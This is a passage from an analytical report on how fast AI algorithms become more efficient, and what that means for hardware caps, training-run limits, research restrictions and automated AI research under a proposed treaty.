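*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues added a yearly improvement to both *N* and *D*, as if later developers had larger models and more text than they really had. They then estimated the rates of improvement that best fitted the results. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the two rates together give the saving in computing. The computing needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95%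 confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3.

Developers were using more computing and better algorithms at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The method also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

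Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured abilities more broadly. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models and related the score to the computing used in training:

capability = *k* × log(training operations) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra computing helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, assuming that models within each generation shared the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

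That result depends heavily on just 12 Llama models. The second generation alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50 times. The authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, uses a simpler method. Across models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least computing any developer had needed to reach each of several scores on a widely used index of AI ability. The median fall in computing needed for these scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

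The rates for individual scores range from 2 to 30,000, so any single summary of them is hard to trust. Commenters on the post also noted that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer reasoning models need less training partly because they do more work per answer. MIRI's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The best guess in Epoch AI's post, which is its author's, is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That guess includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent.

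### Catching up and moving the frontier

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI measures how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less computing. The formula for effective compute should instead use how much further the best-equipped developer can get with the same computing. Catching up is usually easier, because followers know the result is possible and can often train on the leading model's output. Multiplying the installed stock by 60 each year would therefore greatly exaggerate progress at the frontier.

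The catch-up rate matters more for limits on training, such as Scher and colleagues' proposed ban above 10^24 operations and monitoring above 10^22. The next table starts from a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as Grok 4, and shows how long it would be before a developer could match it within each limit.

| Yearly catch-up gain | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Years until 10^22 operations are enough |
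|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The last column is the least reliable because it assumes that efficiency gains continue at the same rate down to very small training runs. Ho and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper that they had no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

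All these estimates treat the efficiency gain as independent of the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small models with and without particular improvements. These reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100, far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for 2014 to 2023.

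Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the runs. They compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run.

Extrapolating to training runs of the size common in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold algorithmic gain since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. They attributed a factor of 352 to switching to the transformer and a factor of 3.7 to a better rule for balancing model size against data. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger runs.

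This is a very long extrapolation, since the LSTM tests used less than 10^17 operations and the target was more than 100,000 times as large. A better-tuned LSTM might also have kept up for longer. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 post without much growth in training computing, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. The evidence for some dependence on scale is good, but the 88% figure is much less certain.

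If the finding is right, the yearly gain *g* comes partly from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers train the same modern design with more computing each year. Its efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The advantage over the LSTM grows without any new invention, and it would stop growing if training runs stayed the same size.

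A production cap would take some time to have this effect, because the mid-2026 stock could carry out about 300 runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, in about three and a half years a single run would need the whole stock for a year. Training runs would have to grow more slowly well before then, which would also slow any gains that depend on larger runs. A direct limit on training runs would have this effect immediately.

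### Where the gains come from

#### Data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared public model designs and data sets for each year from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of design and data set and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. In training runs of 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest design by a factor of 3.7. Most of the data improvement came from better extraction and filtering of web pages.

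Small models may benefit more from clean data than large ones do, because large models have room to learn from messy text too. Patel and Han also point out that many design changes mainly keep large runs stable, a benefit that hardly shows up in small experiments. In a separate measurement, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed.

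#### Model architecture

An ordinary transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on other studies, credit this design with halving the computing needed for training.

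Developers have also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. In a text of 100,000 tokens, relating every token to all those before it takes about 5 billion comparisons. Comparing each token with no more than 2,000 others reduces that to at most 200 million. The reduction applies only to attention, so it matters most for long texts.

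Another improvement, FlashAttention, does the same arithmetic while moving less data to and from memory. It saves time and electricity but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't count as algorithmic progress in these estimates. It still helps developers under a production cap because it raises the utilisation of their chips.

#### Distillation and reasoning

In distillation, a small model is trained on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took 3% as much computing to train. Because the larger model has to be trained first, distillation is very useful for catching up but doesn't by itself let a developer surpass the best existing model. A ban on large training runs would still leave today's large models available for distillation to anyone who has access to them.

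Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their results. On some benchmarks, the first of these models did about as well as an ordinary model trained with ten times as much computing. But they need more computing for each answer, so inference uses up part of the computing saved in training.

#### Two Qwen models

The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, uses all its 72 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter, training it takes 432 billion operations per token. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so training it takes 18 billion operations per token, 1/24 as many.

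MIRI estimates that training Alibaba's newer model took about a tenth of the total computing used to train the older one, so Alibaba must have trained it on roughly twice as many tokens. The newer model still did better on the benchmarks. A tenfold reduction in seven and a half months is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year.

Architecture, data and training methods all changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The newer model's reasoning accounts for much of its lead, since the two models were very close before post-training. The newer model also cost more to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote much longer answers. Under a hardware cap, a developer could train ten such models with the computing power once needed for one, but couldn't necessarily serve more users.

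### Counting the same gain twice

The speedup from shorter number formats can be counted twice, once in the hardware figures and once in the efficiency gain. Suppose a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same H100s and finishes a run in half the time. An analyst who measures progress by chip-hours records an efficiency gain of 2. If the analyst also rates the installed stock by its 8-bit speed, the stock figure is already twice the 16-bit one. Multiplying the two doublings gives a fourfold gain, when the real gain was twofold.

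Ho and colleagues avoid this error in their estimates by counting operations regardless of number length. A stock measured in 16-bit speed then needs a separate correction for shorter formats. So does a stock measured in TPP, because an H100's TPP is the same at 16 bits and 8 bits. A stock measured in 8-bit speed needs no correction if developers already train in 8 bits.

Falling prices can cause a similar error, because better chips and better algorithms both make AI cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It estimated that algorithmic progress accounted for a factor of about 3 a year, after restricting the comparison to open models to reduce the effect of competition and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. An analyst who multiplied the full price decline by the growth in hardware performance would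 count the hardware gains twice.

Multiplying separate algorithmic gains also overstates the total. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the individual improvements gives a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the combined model was 7.9 times as efficient. In Patel and Han's results, multiplying the gains from data and design gives a factor of 44, but using the newest data and design together gave about 15.

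### What a cap still does

A cap still reduces effective compute when algorithms improve. In the previous section's example, a FLOP/s cap leaves the stock about 32 times smaller after five years than it would have been with growth of 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves equally fast with or without a cap, effective compute is also about 32 times smaller. The next table shows how long efficiency gains alone would take to make up that difference.

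| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth of effective compute without a cap | Growth with a constant stock | Years to make up a 32-fold difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | × 4 a year | × 1.6 a year | 7.4 |
| 3 | × 7.5 a year | × 3 a year | 3.2 |
| 10 | × 25 a year | × 10 a year | 1.5 |

After five years, a cap has delayed developers by between one and a half and more than seven years. The delay would be longer if efficiency gains depend on scale, and longer still if scarce hardware also slows research. More efficient models would also let more agents run at once under the cap.

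Hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithmic efficiency rises. If the catch-up gain is threefold a year, the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites could, after four years, do what would have taken about 1,300 H100s at the start. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same level of safety.

### Restricting research as well

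Governments could respond by lowering the training-run limit each year. If the catch-up gain is 3, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^22 in about four years to keep the same models out of reach. If the gain is 16, it would have to fall that far in less than two years. A limit of 10^22 would apply to runs that 16 H100s can finish in about a week, so regulators would have to monitor much smaller machines.

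Scher and colleagues therefore combine hardware controls with restrictions on research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* argues that some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months. It classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers would still know the methods even if governments collected or destroyed the chips.

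The same paper acknowledges that such restrictions would be hard to enforce, because researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate and governments might refuse to open secret programmes to foreign inspectors. But it argues that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if a government recruited many of them. That seems less reassuring if Patel and Han are right about data, because better filtering of web pages doesn't obviously require the world's best AI researchers, and search companies have ordinary reasons to do it.

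The restrictions would also prevent useful work. A method that halves the computing needed for training also saves electricity and could help a hospital train a small medical model. Scher and colleagues want narrow restrictions for this reason, but they concede that their agreement as a whole would give up some benefits of AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

Whether restrictions on research are worth those drawbacks depends on the purpose of the cap. A government that wants to delay AI development by a few years could achieve much of that with hardware limits alone, especially if the lower estimates of efficiency gains are right. Hardware limits alone could not keep a particular capability out of reach for decades. That would also take restrictions on research, which would have to begin before AI systems can do the research themselves, because interviewing human researchers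 would reveal little about work that software can do on permitted chips.

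## Whether scarce computing power slows algorithmic progress

The previous section's delay estimates assume that algorithms improve equally fast with or without a cap. A cap could slow that progress or speed it up. Researchers find better algorithms largely by experiment, and with fewer chips they can run fewer experiments. But a shortage makes efficiency more valuable, so developers may work harder on it. OpenAI, which says demand for its models is growing faster than capacity, already calls efficiency "core to every system design".

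### What past innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, measured how much computing power researchers had used to develop earlier improvements. He chose two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and three of their predecessors, because the developers describe their training in detail. He then listed 36 pre-training techniques that the developers had adopted, leaving out widely cited ideas that they had not adopted.

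For each technique, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The experiments in the transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight P100s. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them all in 28 hours.

Some techniques need few operations but a lot of hardware. Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and a few training steps are enough to test them. ZeRO, one of the nine, splits the data structures used to train a model across many chips, and its inventors tested it on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

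Barnett considers two kinds of cap. An operation cap limits how many operations a researcher or company may perform in a period, such as 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips they own and use. A team could use a large cluster briefly under an operation cap, or run a small one for months under a hardware cap.

He counts a technique as still possible if its original experiments fit under the cap. The table applies that test to his list of 36 techniques, only 23 of which have a hardware figure.

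| Cap | Techniques that fit |
|---|---|
| 10^21 operations | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 operations | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 operations | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 operations | 36 of 36 |
| 1 H100 | 6 of 23 |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 |
| 16 H100s | 15 of 23 |
| 100 H100s | 20 of 23 |

According to Barnett's own summary, a cap of eight H100s, or of the number of operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half the techniques. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

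Losing half the techniques would still slow progress. If all 36 had contributed equally to a threefold yearly gain, half of them would give a yearly gain of √3, or about 1.7, and every improvement would take twice as long. But these caps are far stricter than a production cap, which would leave developers with millions of chips, enough to run any of these experiments. A production cap would make the experiments more expensive, so developers would run fewer.

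### What the count leaves out

The published experiments are the successful ones, and researchers also use computing power on ideas that fail. Barnett therefore accepts that his totals are a lower bound on the computing power researchers used, but not on the amount they needed, because researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

Testing a technique at scale also adds to the computing power needed to develop it. A first paper may show only that the technique works in small models, so someone must then check that it works in large ones. DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 operations to validate one training technique, on top of the 6.6 × 10^22 its inventors had already used.

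The missing hardware figures also make the hardware caps look milder than they are. Of the 12 techniques that took more than 10^22 operations, 10 have no hardware figure. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation would need over a month for 10^22 operations and a year for 10^23, so most of the 10 would have been impractical under an eight-H100 cap. If all 10 were ruled out, the share of techniques that fit under that cap would fall from 57% to 39%.

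A count of techniques also weights a tool for splitting text into tokens as heavily as the transformer. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most computing to find and validate. Barnett's list only partly supports this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two most important changes were the transformer and the rule for balancing model size against data, and the experiments behind the rule took about 2,600 times as many operations as those behind the transformer.

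New techniques are also taking more computing power. Excluding techniques that took very few operations, the number of operations per technique grew 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. If those trends continue to 2028, a typical new technique will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Some of the growth probably reflects researchers using whatever hardware they have, but a cap that looks harmless for the techniques of 2019 could restrict those of 2028 much more.

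### How much computing goes into experiments

Company spending gives a better idea of the cost of failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs, which produced the released models, from the number of operations, the likely utilisation and the price of renting chips.

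| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's, for instance, depends heavily on one model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

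A limit on the size of training runs would therefore not affect most research computing. A production cap would affect it, but each developer could choose what to cut. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. A company in that position could nearly double its research computing without buying more chips, but it would have to give up most of its revenue.

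### Whether researchers can replace computing power

How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on how well people, or AI systems doing their work, can make up for experiments they can't run, for example by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. If researchers' salaries double relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using four times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

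A standard formula shows why it matters whether σ is above or below 1:

research effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is the computing used for experiments and *L* is research labour, weighted equally here to keep the example simple. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(*KL*). *K*, *L* and research effort all start at 1. The table shows how far research effort rises when only labour grows, and how much labour it takes to keep research effort at 1 if computing is halved.

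| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Labour needed if computing halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | no amount is enough |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 1.7 |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, scarce computing power limits how much additional researchers can speed up software progress, but the limit varies enormously and can be too high to matter much to a regulator. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that with ρ = −0.2 (the second row), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by a factor of about 30.

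Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The simplest version of their model gives σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes.

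The other version assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models to remain informative. It therefore replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research computing divided by training computing. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

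The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were different but constant, the error wouldn't matter. But a change in the ratio over time could badly distort the second estimate, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated, and another method lowers it from 2.58 to below 1 (0.89).

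Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the whole debate is based on weak data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much staff and computing power each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

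A cap would have different effects under the two versions. If raw computing matters and σ is 2.58, companies could make up for much of a shortage by hiring more researchers. If near-frontier experiments matter, the effect depends on whether the largest training runs keep growing. A cap that stopped both research computing and training runs from growing would leave the number of such experiments unchanged. Research would slow most if developers kept enlarging their training runs by taking chips from experiments.

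#### A rough estimate of the slowdown

Work by Cunningham and colleagues allows a rough estimate for the middle case, σ = 1. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so they assume efficiency grows as fast as research effort. Research effort grows at the average of the growth rates of staff and computing, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose staff account for a third of spending and keep tripling every year, while computing grows with the world's installed stock.

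In the earlier example of a FLOP/s cap, the stock grows about 1.3-fold a year for four years. Research effort then grows 1.7-fold a year, and after four years efficiency has risen ninefold instead of 81-fold. Once the stock stops growing, the rate falls to 1.4-fold a year. The real slowdown would take longer to appear, because efficiency doesn't respond to research at once. The calculation also ignores any help from AI systems. The slowdown is compatible with Barnett's finding, since a developer would still have enough computing power for any one of his 36 techniques but could try fewer ideas when looking for new ones.

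### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek is the usual example of scarce computing power encouraging efficiency. American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies, so DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which match the H100's peak arithmetic speed but exchange data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek worked hard to use them well. V3 used 17 of the techniques on Barnett's list, including three for 8-bit arithmetic that Llama 3 did not use. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek also seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months while using less computing power for training.

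DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals but still had plenty for experiments. It developed five of the 17 techniques itself, and its published experiments on them took about 5.4 × 10^23 operations in total, a sixth of what V3's final training run needed. Four of the five each took more than 70 times as many operations as the median technique on the list. Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the necessary experiments.

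One company's success can't show that scarcity helped. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have found with more chips, and companies that failed under the same controls don't become well known. DeepSeek also borrowed the other 12 techniques, 11 of them from researchers outside China who faced no such controls. A worldwide cap would affect those researchers too, so a company in DeepSeek's position would have fewer discoveries to borrow.

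### AI systems that do research

AI systems increasingly do research work, and they compete with experiments and customers for the same capped supply of chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months, though it doesn't give the share and cautions that usage alone doesn't measure progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices.

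A cap on chips is weaker when AI systems rather than people do the research, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the computing power set aside for them, divided by the computing power one of them needs at the start. If each initially needs one H100, 10,000 H100s run 10,000 AI researchers at first and 20,000 after efficiency doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that fully automated research could plausibly keep accelerating even if the hardware never grew.

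Cunningham and colleagues call such an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in staff, computing or other outside inputs, which is roughly the situation a strict cap would create. In their model it happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they put at about 1
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index
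- the number of index points gained for each proportional increase in efficiency, about 6.5

One more index point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that its models made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the estimate works out to 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high.

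At 9%, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. A 10% gain in efficiency then leads to a further 6% through better AI researchers, then 3.6%, and so on, until the total approaches 25%. The feedback makes each discovery more valuable, but progress would still slow if nothing else grew. Cunningham and colleagues expect the 9% to rise as models improve. If the product passed 1, progress would accelerate even if hardware were frozen.

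Several things could keep it below 1. A lack of experiments might hold back AI systems doing research just as it holds back people. The research organisation METR tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than it does for people. The economist Philip Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that standard models ignore how hard it is to divide research among ever more workers. Other models leave the question open, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which doesn't cover the case in which a shortage of computing for experiments or training prevents an acceleration.

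The kind of algorithm that researchers find matters as well, because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computing:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising it to 50 adds nothing.

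Past algorithms may favour large runs only because developers expected their runs to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if computing power stayed scarce, researchers, human or AI, might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Such methods would make a treaty harder to enforce, because they would also be the most useful ones for anyone with a small cluster of hidden chips.
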